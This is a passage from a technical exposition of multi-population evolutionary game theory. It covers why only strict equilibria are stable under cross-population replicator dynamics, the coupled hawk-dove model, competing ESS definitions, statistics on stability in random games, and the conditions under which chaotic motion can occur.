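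The split into hawks and doves doesn't depend on the exact form of the replicator equation. Oprea and colleagues consider all *monotone* dynamics, in which the strategy with the higher payoff always gains share. If one population's hawk share is above 2/3 and the other's is below, hawks gain in the population above 2/3 and doves gain in the other, so the shares keep moving apart. If both shares are above 2/3 or both are below, they move in the same direction at first, and their relative speeds determine which population becomes the hawks. The diagonal separates the two basins of attraction under the replicator equation, but the boundary may lie elsewhere under other monotone dynamics.

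### Evolutionary stability requires a strict equilibrium

The hawk-dove result is a special case of a general theorem. When individuals meet only members of other populations, a state is asymptotically stable under the standard replicator equation if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Weibull proves this for any finite number of populations and strategies. Since each population uses a single strategy at a strict equilibrium, no mixture can be asymptotically stable.

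Evolutionary stability leads to the same set of states. Under Weibull's definition, whenever rare mutants appear in one or more populations, the residents of at least one population must earn more than the mutants in that population. Only strict equilibria meet this seemingly mild requirement.

To see why, suppose that residents of the first population use a mixed strategy and a few mutants there use just one of the strategies in the mixture. At a Nash equilibrium every strategy in the mixture earns the same, so the mutants earn as much as the residents. In a single population the second ESS condition could still protect the residents, because the mutants would sometimes meet each other and might do badly. Here the mutants meet only the second population, which hasn't changed. They therefore earn as much as the residents however common they become, and selection doesn't remove them. At a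 strict equilibrium, mutants earn less than residents as long as there are few enough of them.

The result goes back to Selten's *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978), published in a journal in 1980. Selten's theorem concerns one population whose members can be in either role and have a plan for each. Weibull points out that the same pairs of strategies are evolutionarily stable whether the model has one such population or two separate ones.

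Contests between owners and intruders illustrate the theorem. Suppose every animal plays hawk two thirds of the time in both roles, and a few "bourgeois" mutants play hawk as owners and dove as intruders. Both types average 5 against residents, but against mutants a resident averages 7 and a mutant 9, so bourgeois spreads. The same mixture is an ESS when the animals can't tell owner from intruder.

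### Ties between pure strategies

One half of the dynamic theorem, that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, is easy to prove. At a strict equilibrium, every unused strategy earns less than its population's average. By continuity, these strategies also earn less than average at all nearby states, so their shares shrink to zero and the system returns to the equilibrium.

The other half has to exclude two kinds of Nash equilibrium, mixtures and single strategies that tie with an alternative. A game of market entry, of a kind that Weibull analyses, shows what goes wrong with a tie. A firm can enter a market or stay out, and the monopolist there can yield or fight. Suppose that the firm gets 1 and the monopolist 4 if the firm stays out. If it enters, each gets 2 when the monopolist yields and 0 when the monopolist fights. With $x$ for the share of firms that enter and $y$ for the share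 of monopolists that yield,

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(2y-1),\qquad \dot y = 2x\,y(1-y).$$

The state in which nobody enters and every monopolist would fight is a Nash equilibrium. It isn't strict, because a monopolist that would yield also earns 4 as long as nobody enters. If a few monopolists become willing to yield, selection doesn't return them to fighting, so the state is not asymptotically stable.

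The entry game also shows that selection can leave a poor strategy in place. A monopolist never does worse by yielding than by fighting, and does better whenever any firm enters. But if 10 percent of firms enter and 20 percent of monopolists yield at the start, entry dies out while about 73 percent of monopolists would still fight. Fighting survives because too few firms enter for selection to eliminate it. If 40 percent of monopolists yield at the start instead, entry first drops to about 8 percent. By then half of the monopolists yield, and entry then grows until every firm enters and every monopolist yields, which is the game's strict equilibrium.

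### Why no mixture attracts

The exclusion of mixtures rests on a geometric argument, which Weibull credits to Amann and Hofbauer and to Hofbauer and Sigmund. Take two populations with two strategies each. Let $f(y)$ be the payoff advantage of strategy 1 in the first population and $g(x)$ its advantage in the second, so that

$$\dot x = x(1-x)\,f(y),\qquad \dot y = y(1-y)\,g(x).$$

Now divide both right-hand sides by $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$, which is positive at every interior state:

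$$\dot x = \frac{f(y)}{y(1-y)},\qquad \dot y = \frac{g(x)}{x(1-x)}.$$

The state now moves along the same paths at a different speed, so the division cannot turn an attracting interior point into one that doesn't attract, or the reverse. The advantage of the new form is its *divergence*, the rate at which the motion expands or contracts small areas:

$$\frac{\partial \dot x}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial \dot y}{\partial y} = 0+0 = 0.$$

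Both terms are zero because neither speed depends on the share that it changes. As a small disc of starting states moves according to these equations, it may stretch into a long thin strip, but its area stays the same. No interior point can be asymptotically stable, because every state in a small disc around it would then converge to the point, and the disc's area would shrink towards zero. For the same reason, no closed loop in the interior can attract all the paths near it.

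The advantages $f$ and $g$ need not be linear. The argument requires only that a population's own mix of strategies does not affect the payoff differences within it. The single-population hawk-dove game does not meet this condition, because the hawks' advantage $6-9s$ falls as hawks spread, so areas can contract.

With more strategies, let $P$ be the product of all strategy shares in all populations. After the removal of one redundant share per population, the replicator equation expands or contracts small volumes at the rate

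$$\sum_i\sum_h\left(f_{ih}-\bar f_i\right) = \frac{\dot P}{P}.$$

The equality holds because each term of the sum is the proportional growth rate of one share, and the proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' proportional growth rates. Dividing the equations by $P$ subtracts exactly $\dot P/P$ from the expansion rate, so the new system preserves volume and no interior state can attract nearby states.

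Mixtures that leave out some strategies lie on the boundary of the state space. Absent strategies stay absent, so the same argument rules out these mixtures when applied only to the strategies in use. That leaves the states where each population uses a single strategy. If a population's strategy ties with an alternative, there is no motion between the two, as with the monopolists, and the state doesn't attract, so only strict equilibria can.

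Weibull shows that a mixture still can't attract nearby states if each population adjusts at its own constant speed. Under the adjusted equation a mixture can attract them, as in matching pennies, because that equation divides by average payoffs, which vary from state to state.

For two strategies each, the eigenvalues at a mixed equilibrium also have a simple form. The diagonal entries of the matrix are zero, so

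$$\lambda = \pm\sqrt{x(1-x)\,y(1-y)\,f'(y)\,g'(x)}.$$

If the slopes $f'$ and $g'$ have the same sign, the equilibrium is a saddle. If they have opposite signs, the eigenvalues are purely imaginary. Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, add that the linear approximation is reliable here. The system has a conserved quantity, so the equilibrium is a true centre, surrounded by closed paths rather than slow spirals.

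### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the standard example of a game with no strict equilibrium. Let $x$ and $y$ be the shares of heads in the first and second populations, where the first wins when the coins match. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the advantage of heads is $2(2y-1)$ in the first population and $-2(2x-1)$ in the second. Each advantage is linear in the other population's share of heads, with slopes of 4 and −4. At the only Nash equilibrium, $x = y = 1/2$, the eigenvalues are $\pm i$, so small loops around it take about $2\pi \approx 6.3$ units of time. If a loss is worth 0 instead, the payoff differences are halved, the eigenvalues are $\pm i/2$, and a loop takes twice as long.

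The product $V = x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant along each loop and so determines its width. A start at $x=y=0.75$ gives $V \approx 0.035$. The share of heads in the first population is furthest from one half when $y=1/2$, where $x(1-x)\approx 0.141$. Both populations' shares therefore swing between about 17 and 83 percent, with the second a quarter of a loop ahead of the first. When most of the second population shows heads, heads spreads in the first. The second then turns to tails, the first follows, and the second turns back to heads.

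Over a full loop, $x$, $y$ and each population's payoff average to their equilibrium values. The logarithm of $x/(1-x)$ changes at rate $2(2y-1)$ and returns to its starting value after a loop, so $y$ averages one half. The same calculation for the second population shows that $x$ averages one half. Heads players in the first population earn $2y-1$, and the relative growth rate of their share is $2y-1$ minus the population's mean payoff. Both this growth rate and $2y-1$ average zero over a loop, so the mean payoff does too.

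An observer who saw only long-run averages could therefore conclude that both populations were at the Nash equilibrium, although neither ever settles there. The loops depend on the exact form of the equation. Weibull notes that an arbitrarily small change in the dynamics can make the equilibrium attract or repel nearby states. A low rate of mutation is one such change. With three strategies in each of two populations, the motion can be chaotic.

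### Stable sets of strategies

If a game has no strict equilibria, the theorem gives no state as a prediction. Ritzberger and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal-Form Games*, looked instead for stable sets of states. A *face* of the state space is the set of all states in which each population uses only strategies from a given subset of its own. The faces of the square are its corners, its edges and the whole square.

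In Weibull's account of the result, a face is asymptotically stable exactly when it is *closed under weakly better replies*, meaning that at every state in the face, each strategy outside it earns less than the average payoff of its population. This condition can be checked from the payoff tables alone. It gives the same answer for every dynamics in which strategies with above-average payoffs gain share and those with below-average payoffs lose it, including both the standard and the adjusted equations. A single corner meets the condition exactly when it is a strict equilibrium.

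Every game has at least one such face, because the whole state space qualifies. Ritzberger and Weibull also proved that each of these faces contains a connected set of Nash equilibria that persists under small changes in the payoffs.

Weibull applies the method to a signalling game. A sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and signals "strong" or "weak". The receiver then fights or retreats. A false signal reduces the sender's payoff by 10, and a fight reduces it by 20. In a fight, the receiver gains 10 against a weak sender and loses 10 against a strong one. Each side has four strategies, which gives 16 combinations, but the smallest stable face has only four of them. In it, senders either always signal "strong" or tell the truth, and receivers either always retreat or fight only when they see "weak".

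The method doesn't determine what happens within this face. If all senders signal "strong", receivers can drift towards always retreating without lowering their payoff. Once more than half of them always retreat, weak senders get a higher payoff by telling the truth. When weak senders are truthful, receivers do better by fighting when the signal is "weak". Populations may keep moving around the face in this way.

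The method gives no prediction for matching pennies, since the smallest stable face is the whole square. Smaller sets that aren't faces can attract under some dynamics, but they may have little to do with equilibrium. For instance, when the paths in matching pennies spiral outward, they approach the boundary of the square, which Weibull notes contains no Nash equilibrium.

*Strictness and Evolutionary Stability* (Balkenborg, 1994) extends strict equilibrium to sets in another way. A *strict equilibrium set* is a set of Nash equilibria with the property that if one population switches to an equally good strategy, the result is still in the set. If a game lists the same strategy twice under different names, no equilibrium that uses it is strict, but the set of equilibria that use either version can be a strict equilibrium set. Matching pennies has no strict equilibrium set. At its only equilibrium,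 heads is as good as the even mixture for the first population, but if that population switches to heads, the result is no longer a Nash equilibrium.

### Rival definitions of an ESS

Another response is to change the definition of evolutionary stability so that some mixtures count as stable. Dubey and colleagues compare several definitions in use for two populations, which differ in how they combine the two populations' payoffs. Work by Selten and by Schuster and coauthors led to a requirement that residents do better than mutants in both populations. Taylor's definition, which Boll and colleagues call the *Taylor ESS*, adds up the residents' advantages across the populations. Ross Cressman's *two-species ESS* and Hofbauer and Sigmund's *Nash–Pareto pair* require residents to have an advantage in at least one population.

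The differences are easy to calculate for two strategies. Let $u$ and $w$ be the deviations of the two populations from the mixed equilibrium. The residents' advantage over the deviating mixture is $-f'uw$ in the first population and $-g'uw$ in the second. In the hawk-dove game both advantages equal $9uw$. If one population deviates towards hawk and the other towards dove, $uw$ is negative and the residents do worse in both populations. In matching pennies the advantages are $-4uw$ and $4uw$, so when both populations deviate the residents always win in one population and lose in the other. This gives:

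| Where residents must do better | Hawk-dove, both shares 2/3 | Matching pennies, both shares 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| in both populations | fails | fails |
| in the sum over both | fails | fails |
| in at least one, with mutants in one or both populations | fails | fails |
| in at least one, with mutants always in both populations | fails | passes |

No mixed equilibrium passes the test in both populations, and none passes the test on the sum. Geritz (2011) gives a short proof for the sum. If the mutant differs from the resident in only one role, the payoffs in the other role are the same on both sides of the inequality and cancel. If the mutant's strategy also earns the same payoff as the resident's, the remaining inequality would require that payoff to be smaller than itself.

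The test in the last row of the table separates centres from saddles. An equilibrium passes when $f'$ and $g'$ have opposite signs, which is also the condition for imaginary eigenvalues. The equilibrium of matching pennies therefore has a static property that the unstable mixture of hawks and doves lacks. Dubey and colleagues also find the test useful because a mixture that passes can be asymptotically stable under other dynamics, such as the adjusted equation.

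The mixture passes this test only if mutants appear in both populations at once. If they appear in just one, either $u$ or $w$ is zero, so both advantages disappear and the mixture fails. This restriction is odd, because rare and independent mutations would usually appear in one population at a time. Hofbauer and Sigmund's definition excludes one-population mutants, whereas Cressman's admits them and so accepts only strict equilibria in purely cross-population games. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the populations return to the equilibrium under the standard equation.

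The test in both populations can be too permissive with pure strategies. Dubey and colleagues give an example that, after a choice of convenient payoffs, has the equations

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(1-y),\qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(1-x).$$

The state $x=y=1$ meets the definition of stability if mutants must appear in both populations. But the ratio of $y$ to $x$ never changes, so populations that start at $x=0.8$ and $y=0.6$ end at $x=1$ and $y=0.75$. Once the first population has lost its second strategy, the two strategies in the other population earn the same payoff and selection stops.

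Jeroen Swinkels proposed a different restriction on mutants, which Weibull also describes. Mutants count as a threat only if their strategies are best replies to the population mix after they arrive. The hawk-dove mixture fails this test, because when hawks enter one population and doves enter the other, each strategy is a best reply to the other population's new mix. Matching pennies passes, because after any small entry at least one group of mutants would do better with another strategy. Swinkels had economic applications in mind, where newcomers such as firms may anticipate the market they enter. The restriction is harder to defend for inherited behaviour, because mutations arise whether or not they suit the population.

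### Cycles as equilibria

Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2024), in *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games*, kept the oscillations and changed the concept of equilibrium. They were motivated by cycles in nature, including those of cichlid fish and side-blotched lizards. Their model has separate generations and allows meetings within each population as well as between them. If $d_t$ is the advantage of strategy 1 in the first population in generation $t$, its share changes by

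$$x_{t+1}-x_t = x_t(1-x_t)\,d_t.$$

If the populations return to their starting state after $m$ generations, these changes sum to zero. The factor $2x_t(1-x_t)$ is the probability that two randomly chosen members use different strategies, which Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty call *heterogeneity*. So the two strategies have equal total payoffs over a cycle when each generation's payoffs are weighted by its heterogeneity. This extends the condition for a mixed Nash equilibrium, where the two strategies have equal payoffs in every generation, to cycles.

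They then extended the two-species ESS in the same way. For every orbit that starts close to the cycle, the cycle's starting mixture must have a higher weighted payoff than that orbit's starting mixture in at least one population. They proved that every asymptotically stable cycle meets this condition. A cycle can meet it without being asymptotically stable, because a strong push away from the cycle in one population can outweigh the pull towards it in the other.

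The proposal gives recurring behaviour an interpretation in terms of payoffs, which neither strict equilibrium nor stable faces provide. But the equality of weighted payoffs nearly restates the fact that the cycle repeats, because the weight is the factor that sets the speed of change in the equation. Every interior cycle therefore satisfies the equality, stable or not. The condition also depends on a particular equation and its orbits, whereas a Nash equilibrium can be found from the payoff tables alone.

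It also does not make the loops of matching pennies stable. In continuous time, each neighbouring state stays on its own loop, so no loop attracts nearby states. The volume argument rules out an attracting loop in any purely cross-population game under the standard equation. In discrete time with payoffs of 1 and −1, each step near the equilibrium multiplies the distance from it by about $\sqrt 2$, and the populations spiral outward. Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty left the extension to continuous time for later work.

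## What changes when individuals also meet members of their own population?

The theorem that only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable applies when nobody's payoff depends on members of their own population, which is a strong restriction. Predators compete for prey with their own species as well as with others, and village traders bargain with neighbours as well as with visitors. *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games* (Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2016) gives these examples and builds a model in which payoffs depend on meetings both within and between populations. The one-population and two-population models are its extreme cases.

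### The coupled hawk-dove game

Two populations of equal size play the hawk-dove game. The *coupling parameter* κ is the weight of meetings with the other population, so individuals meet only their own population when κ = 0 and only the other when κ = 1. Each individual uses the same strategy in both kinds of meeting, perhaps because it cannot tell which population an opponent comes from, or because switching is too difficult, as when a firm's strategy is built into its management structure.

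With hawk shares $s$ and $r$, a member of the first population faces a hawk with probability $(1-\kappa)s+\kappa r$. For the standard payoffs the replicator equations become

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot s &= s(1-s)\left[6-9\big((1-\kappa)s+\kappa r\big)\right],\\
\dot r &= r(1-r)\left[6-9\big((1-\kappa)r+\kappa s\big)\right].
\end{aligned}$$

In *Three essays on equilibrium selection with coupled populations*, Martínez Martínez (2016) derives the weight κ from the relative size of the stakes in the two kinds of meeting, so κ need not be a frequency. If both kinds of meeting are equally common but the payoff differences are twice as large between populations as within them, κ is 2/3.

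The state with two thirds hawks in both populations is a rest point for every κ. The linear test there uses the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}-2(1-\kappa) & -2\kappa\\ -2\kappa & -2(1-\kappa)\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are −2 and $4\kappa-2$. If both populations have the same surplus of hawks, the surplus shrinks at rate 2 whatever the value of κ, because everybody meets the extra hawks in either case. A gap between the two hawk shares changes at rate $4\kappa-2$. Meetings within a population close the gap, since hawks do worst where hawks are common, and meetings between populations widen it. The two effects cancel at κ = 1/2.

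The same threshold applies far from the mixture. The difference between the logarithms of the two populations' hawk-to-dove ratios changes at rate $9(2\kappa-1)(s-r)$, which equals the earlier $9(s-r)$ at κ = 1. Below κ = 1/2, the difference always shrinks, and both populations approach two thirds hawks from any starting state in which each contains hawks and doves. At κ = 1/2, everyone in effect plays against the two populations pooled together. Every state with $s+r=4/3$ is then a rest point, so selection determines the total number of hawks but not how they are divided between the populations.

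Above 1/2 the gap widens until the more hawkish population, say the first, consists only of hawks. A member of the second population then faces a hawk with probability $\kappa+(1-\kappa)r$. As long as this is below 2/3, playing hawk pays in the second population too, so some hawks remain there. Their share settles at

$$r=\frac{2-3\kappa}{3(1-\kappa)}.$$

At κ = 0.6, the share of hawks in the second population is 0.2/1.2, or one sixth. Members of that population face a hawk with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/6 = 2/3, so their hawks and doves both earn 5. Members of the first population, all hawks, face a hawk with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 1/2 and earn 7.5, whereas a dove would earn only 6. The eigenvalues are −1.5 and −0.5, so this *hybrid* state, which has no counterpart in either extreme model, is asymptotically stable.

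From κ = 2/3 onwards, meetings with the all-hawk population are enough by themselves to make dove the better strategy in the second population, and its last hawks disappear. The outcomes at several values of κ are:

| κ | Hawks in the first population | Hawks in the second | Payoff in the first | Payoff in the second | Slowest rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
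| 0.4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | all | 1/6 | 7.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | all | none | 12 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | all | none | 15 | 3 | 3 |

The last column gives the rate at which the slowest small disturbance dies out. At κ = 1/2, the second population's final hawk share drops abruptly from 2/3 to 1/3, but the change happens slowly. At κ = 0.51, a gap of 0.1 percentage points takes about 115 units of time to grow to 10 percentage points in the linear approximation, compared with 2.3 units at κ = 1.

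For a resource of value $v$ and an injury cost $c$, the mixture is still stable up to κ = 1/2. Full separation begins when κ reaches the larger of $v/c$ and $1-v/c$. If $v$ is half of $c$, the two thresholds coincide and there is no hybrid regime. If $v$ is less than half of $c$, the population that plays a single strategy in the hybrid state is all doves. Benndorf and colleagues conclude that the predictions of both extreme models still hold with a moderate amount of the other kind of meeting, though the limit is somewhat lower for the two-population model than for the one-population model.

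### Why stable mixing becomes possible

The volume argument against stable mixtures required that a population's own shares have no effect on its payoff differences. With κ below 1 they do have an effect. After the same division by $s(1-s)\,r(1-r)$ as before, small areas expand at the rate

$$-9(1-\kappa)\left[\frac{1}{r(1-r)}+\frac{1}{s(1-s)}\right],$$

which was zero at κ = 1 and is now negative everywhere. A disc of starting states can therefore shrink to a point. It doesn't have to, however. Between κ = 1/2 and κ = 1 a small disc around the mixture loses area and still grows longer along one direction, so the mixture remains a saddle.

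For any two populations with two strategies each and payoffs that are linear in the shares, the advantage of strategy 1 can be written as

$$f = a_1x+a_2y+a_3,\qquad g = b_1x+b_2y+b_3$$

in the first and second population. The coefficients $a_1$ and $b_2$ measure the effect of a population on itself. An interior equilibrium passes the linear test for stability if

$$a_1x(1-x)+b_2y(1-y)<0 \quad\text{and}\quad a_1b_2>a_2b_1.$$

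In a purely cross-population game $a_1$ and $b_2$ are zero, so the left-hand condition can never hold.

Matching pennies was on the borderline between spiraling in and spiraling out, so even a small own-population effect changes its behavior. If each side of the coin loses a little value as it becomes common in one's own population, the advantage of heads is $2(2y-1)-\varepsilon(2x-1)$ in the first population and $-2(2x-1)-\varepsilon(2y-1)$ in the second, where ε is the strength of the effect. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium change from $\pm i$ to $-\varepsilon/2\pm i$, so for any positive ε the populations spiral in to equal shares. With ε = 0.1, their distance from equilibrium halves about every 14 units of time, or a little over two loops. If ε is negative, so that individuals gain by conforming to their own population, the populations spiral outward.

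### Ten sets of stable outcomes

Two coupled populations might play games other than hawk-dove. Martínez Martínez also allowed the game within populations to differ from the game between them. For instance, members of a population might face a prisoner's dilemma among themselves while competing with the other population for a resource. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) analysed the general class of symmetric games with two strategies and found ten regions with different sets of attractors. Martínez Martínez also lists ten such sets, presumably the same ones.

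The number can be explained from the outcomes in which each population uses one strategy. Both may use strategy 1, both may use strategy 2, or they may split, in which case either population can be the one on strategy 1. Any combination of these three outcomes can be stable, from a single one to all three together, which makes seven sets. If none of them is stable, three possibilities are left:

- Both populations mix, with the same shares.
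- One population uses only strategy 1 and the other mixes.
- One population uses only strategy 2 and the other mixes.

In these symmetric games, a stable outcome with mixing never occurs alongside a stable outcome without it.

In the stag hunt, all three single-strategy outcomes can be stable. If individuals play it both within their own population and with the other, the advantage of hunting stag is $(1-\kappa)(2s-1)+\kappa(2r-1)$. When one population hunts stag and the other hare, this equals $1-2\kappa$ among the stag hunters and $2\kappa-1$ among the hare hunters. The two populations can therefore keep different conventions when κ is below 1/2, but only a common convention is stable when κ is above 1/2.

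Intermediate values of κ can also produce outcomes that one would not expect from either extreme. Suppose that in meetings within a population, strategy 1 is better by 2 when nobody there uses it and by 4 when everybody does. In meetings with the other population, it is worse by 1 when nobody there uses it and by 5 when everybody does. At κ = 0 both populations use strategy 1, and at κ = 1 both use strategy 2. At κ = 1/2 one population uses strategy 1 and the other uses strategy 2. Strategy 1's advantage is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the first population and (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5 in the second, so nobody in either gains by switching. If both populations used strategy 1, its advantage would be −0.5, and if neither did, it would be 0.5, so the states in which both use the same strategy are unstable. Martínez Martínez counted twenty-one different sequences of regimes as κ rises from 0 to 1, and the longest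 ones occur in games like this, where the two kinds of meeting favour opposite strategies.

### A test of stability for two species

When individuals also meet members of their own population, mixed equilibria can again be evolutionarily stable, but the right test for stability is less obvious than with one population. One candidate is Cressman's two-species ESS ("species" here means population). In Dubey and colleagues' version, a state meets this test if, after any small disturbance, the original mixture would earn more than the disturbed one in at least one of the two populations, with payoffs calculated at the disturbed state.

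A simpler idea would be to apply the one-population test twice, once to each population while the other stays at its equilibrium. The coupled hawk-dove game shows why that isn't enough. Let $u$ and $w$ be the deviations of the two hawk shares from 2/3. The residents' advantages over the deviating mixtures are

$$9u\left[(1-\kappa)u+\kappa w\right]\quad\text{and}\quad 9w\left[(1-\kappa)w+\kappa u\right].$$

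If only the first population deviates, $w$ is zero and its residents have the advantage $9(1-\kappa)u^2$, which is positive for every κ below 1. The same holds if only the second population deviates. The mixture therefore passes both one-population tests even at κ = 0.9, where it is a saddle. Neither test includes the disturbance that grows, which is a surplus of hawks in one population together with a shortage in the other.

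The two-species test includes the case $w=-u$, where both advantages equal $9(1-2\kappa)u^2$. Above κ = 1/2, the residents therefore lose in both populations and the mixture fails. Below 1/2, the residents always win in at least one population, the one that has deviated further, so the test gives the same threshold as the eigenvalues. Requiring the residents to win in both populations would be too strict. At κ = 0.2, for example, the mixture is stable, but with a surplus of one percentage point in the first population and a shortage of ten in the second, the first population's residents do worse than its deviants.

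Taylor's test, which adds up the advantages in the two populations, also gives 1/2 here, but its answer depends on the units of payoff. Multiplying all payoffs in the second population by ten makes the test reject the mixture at κ = 0.4. The mixture remains stable, since the change only makes the second population adjust faster. The two-species test isn't affected, because it never compares payoffs across populations.

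A two-species ESS is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, however many strategies each population has. The converse fails even with two strategies per population. For example, an equilibrium with equal shares and the slopes $a_1=1$, $a_2=4$, $b_1=-4$ and $b_2=-3$ passes the linear test, since $(1-3)/4$ is negative and $a_1b_2=-3$ exceeds $a_2b_1=-16$. But it isn't a two-species ESS, because $a_1$ is positive, so when only the first population deviates, its deviants earn more than its residents. The second population's response restores the equilibrium, and a test that compares payoffs at a single moment doesn't account for that response.

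### Three or more species

The guarantee weakens when there are more than two populations. Cressman, Garay and Hofbauer (2001), in *Evolutionary Stability Concepts for N-Species Frequency-Dependent Interactions*, found that the ESS concept then splits into two. The first, an *N-species ESS*, ensures stability in the monomorphic system, where all residents of a species use the same, possibly mixed, strategy, but not in the polymorphic system, where members of a species use different strategies and the replicator equation describes their shares. The second, *RL-stability*, implies global asymptotic stability in both systems, with or without mutations.

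An example with three populations in a ring shows how the reasoning for two populations breaks down. Each population has two strategies, with equal shares at equilibrium. If $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are the deviations in the share of strategy 1, let its advantage be

$$-u_1-3u_2,\qquad -u_2-3u_3,\qquad -u_3-3u_1$$

in the three populations. The residents' advantages over the deviants are then $u_1(u_1+3u_2)$, $u_2(u_2+3u_3)$ and $u_3(u_3+3u_1)$. For the residents to win nowhere, each deviation would need the opposite sign to the next one round the ring. That is impossible with three populations, because after two changes of sign the third deviation has the same sign as the first. So the residents always do better than the deviants in at least one population.

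The equilibrium is nevertheless unstable. Two of its eigenvalues are about $0.125\pm0.65i$, so the state spirals away from it. At each moment some population is moving back towards equal shares, but the disturbance grows as it travels round the ring. With two populations in a ring, the signs can alternate, so a similarly strong cross-effect would make the mixture fail the test.

### How common is stable mixing?

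In *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, Song, Duong and Han (2026) asked how often the outcomes in the examples above occur when payoffs are random. Each population has two strategies, and individuals meet members of their own and of the other populations with equal weight. A game with two populations then has 16 payoffs, one for each pairing of the four strategies, and a game with three populations has 36. They drew each payoff independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and kept it fixed while the populations evolved. They derived most of the probabilities mathematically and checked them by simulating a million games per setting.

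With two populations, an interior equilibrium exists with probability 0.216, and it exists and is asymptotically stable with probability 0.054. The second probability is exactly a quarter of the first because reversing the sign of every payoff in one population reverses that population's motion but does not move the equilibrium. Reversing the payoffs in neither population, either one, or both gives four equally likely games with the same interior equilibrium, and by the linear test that equilibrium is stable in exactly one of them.

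Song and colleagues then removed one kind of meeting at a time:

| Who meets whom | Interior equilibrium exists | It exists and is stable |
|---|---|---|
| only the other population | 1/4 | 0 |
| both populations | 0.216 | 0.054 |
| only one's own population | 1/4 | 1/16 |

The existence of a mixed equilibrium is a poor guide to whether mixing will last. When individuals meet only their own population, the two populations play unrelated games. Each game has an interior equilibrium with probability 1/2 and a stable one, of the hawk-dove type, with probability 1/4. Both games therefore have an interior equilibrium with probability 1/4, and both have a stable one with probability 1/16. When individuals meet only the other population, an interior equilibrium also exists with probability 1/4, but it is always a saddle or a centre and so is never asymptotically stable.

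Random two-population games have, on average, about six times as many stable hybrid states as stable fully mixed states. Each of the square's four edges has a stable equilibrium with probability 1/12, so the average number of stable hybrid states per game is 1/3. Hybrid states seem confined to a narrow band of κ in the hawk-dove game, but they are fairly common when payoffs have no special structure.

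Many games have more than one stable equilibrium. With two populations, 34.6 percent of the games had at least two, 64.7 percent had exactly one and 0.7 percent had none. Some games have both a stable mixture and a stable state in which each population uses a single strategy. This combination cannot occur in the symmetric games of Benndorf and colleagues, so it depends on differences between the populations. In one game without a stable equilibrium, the populations approached a cycle along the edges of the square, with each population in turn coming close to using a single strategy.

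With three populations, full mixing was rarer and multiple outcomes were more common. An interior equilibrium existed with probability 0.092 and was stable in just under 1 percent of games, while 41.4 percent of games had at least two stable equilibria. The starting state therefore matters more often with three populations than with two.

The results depend on what is random. Instead of payoffs, one can draw the six coefficients $a_1$ to $b_3$ of the equations independently. Song and colleagues found that an interior equilibrium then exists with probability only 1/12 and is also stable with probability 1/48. The reason is that one payoff usually enters several coefficients. Write $\beta_{ij}$ for the payoff to strategy $i$ against strategy $j$, with 1 and 2 as the first population's strategies and 3 and 4 as the second's. Then

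$$\begin{aligned}
a_1&=\beta_{11}-\beta_{21}+\beta_{22}-\beta_{12},\\
a_3&=\beta_{12}-\beta_{22}+\beta_{14}-\beta_{24}.
\end{aligned}$$

The payoffs $\beta_{12}$ and $\beta_{22}$ appear in both lines with opposite signs, which gives $a_1$ and $a_3$ a correlation of −1/2. A strategy with a large advantage when it is rare (a large $a_3$) therefore tends to lose that advantage as it spreads. This makes its advantage more likely to reach zero inside the square than it would be if the coefficients were independent.

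Drawing the coefficients independently also makes the answer depend on how the strategies are labelled. An equilibrium on the edge $x=0$ then exists with probability 0.25 and one on the edge $x=1$ with probability 0.196, though the two edges differ only in which strategy is numbered 1. Drawing payoffs instead gives 1/3 for every edge, which makes it the more natural choice when nothing is known about a game. Even so, Song and colleagues present their figures as benchmarks for these particular distributions. Payoffs in real conflicts are rarely independent. In the hawk-dove game, for example, the value of the resource and the cost of injury determine every payoff difference.

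## How complicated can the motion become?

In the examples so far, the populations settled down, circled in closed loops or moved along the edges of the state space from corner to corner. *Chaotic* motion is more complicated. It stays within bounds but never repeats, and small differences between starting states grow exponentially, so even forecasts based on very precise initial measurements soon fail.

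Whether chaos is possible depends first on the number of dimensions. Two populations with two strategies each move in a square, and one population with three strategies moves in a triangle. Every state has only one direction of motion, so two paths can't cross, which in two dimensions restricts where each path can go. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path there must approach a rest point, a closed loop, or a ring of rest points joined by paths. In three or more dimensions, paths can pass around each other, so the theorem doesn't rule out chaos for three populations with two strategies each, which move in a cube, or for two populations with three strategies each, which move in four dimensions.

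The theorem also requires continuous motion. If shares change in jumps, a path can jump across its earlier course. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos with only two strategies per player. In an example from *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, one of two equally large groups learns three times as fast as the other. When both learn slowly, the system converges, but as the overall learning rate rises it becomes unstable or chaotic.

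### Motion without friction

Some two-population games have the same structure as a mechanical system without friction. Matching pennies is the simplest case. Let $x$ and $y$ be the shares of heads, and replace them with $u = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$ and $w = \log\frac{y}{1-y}$. With

$$E = -2\log[x(1-x)] - 2\log[y(1-y)],$$

the replicator equations become

$$\dot u = \frac{\partial E}{\partial w},\qquad \dot w = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial u}.$$

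A ball that rolls without friction in a valley obeys equations of this form, with $u$ as its position, $w$ as its momentum and $E$ as its energy. The ball never comes to rest at the bottom because it loses no energy. In the game dynamics, $E$ is $-2\log V$, where $V$ is the product that stays constant along each loop.

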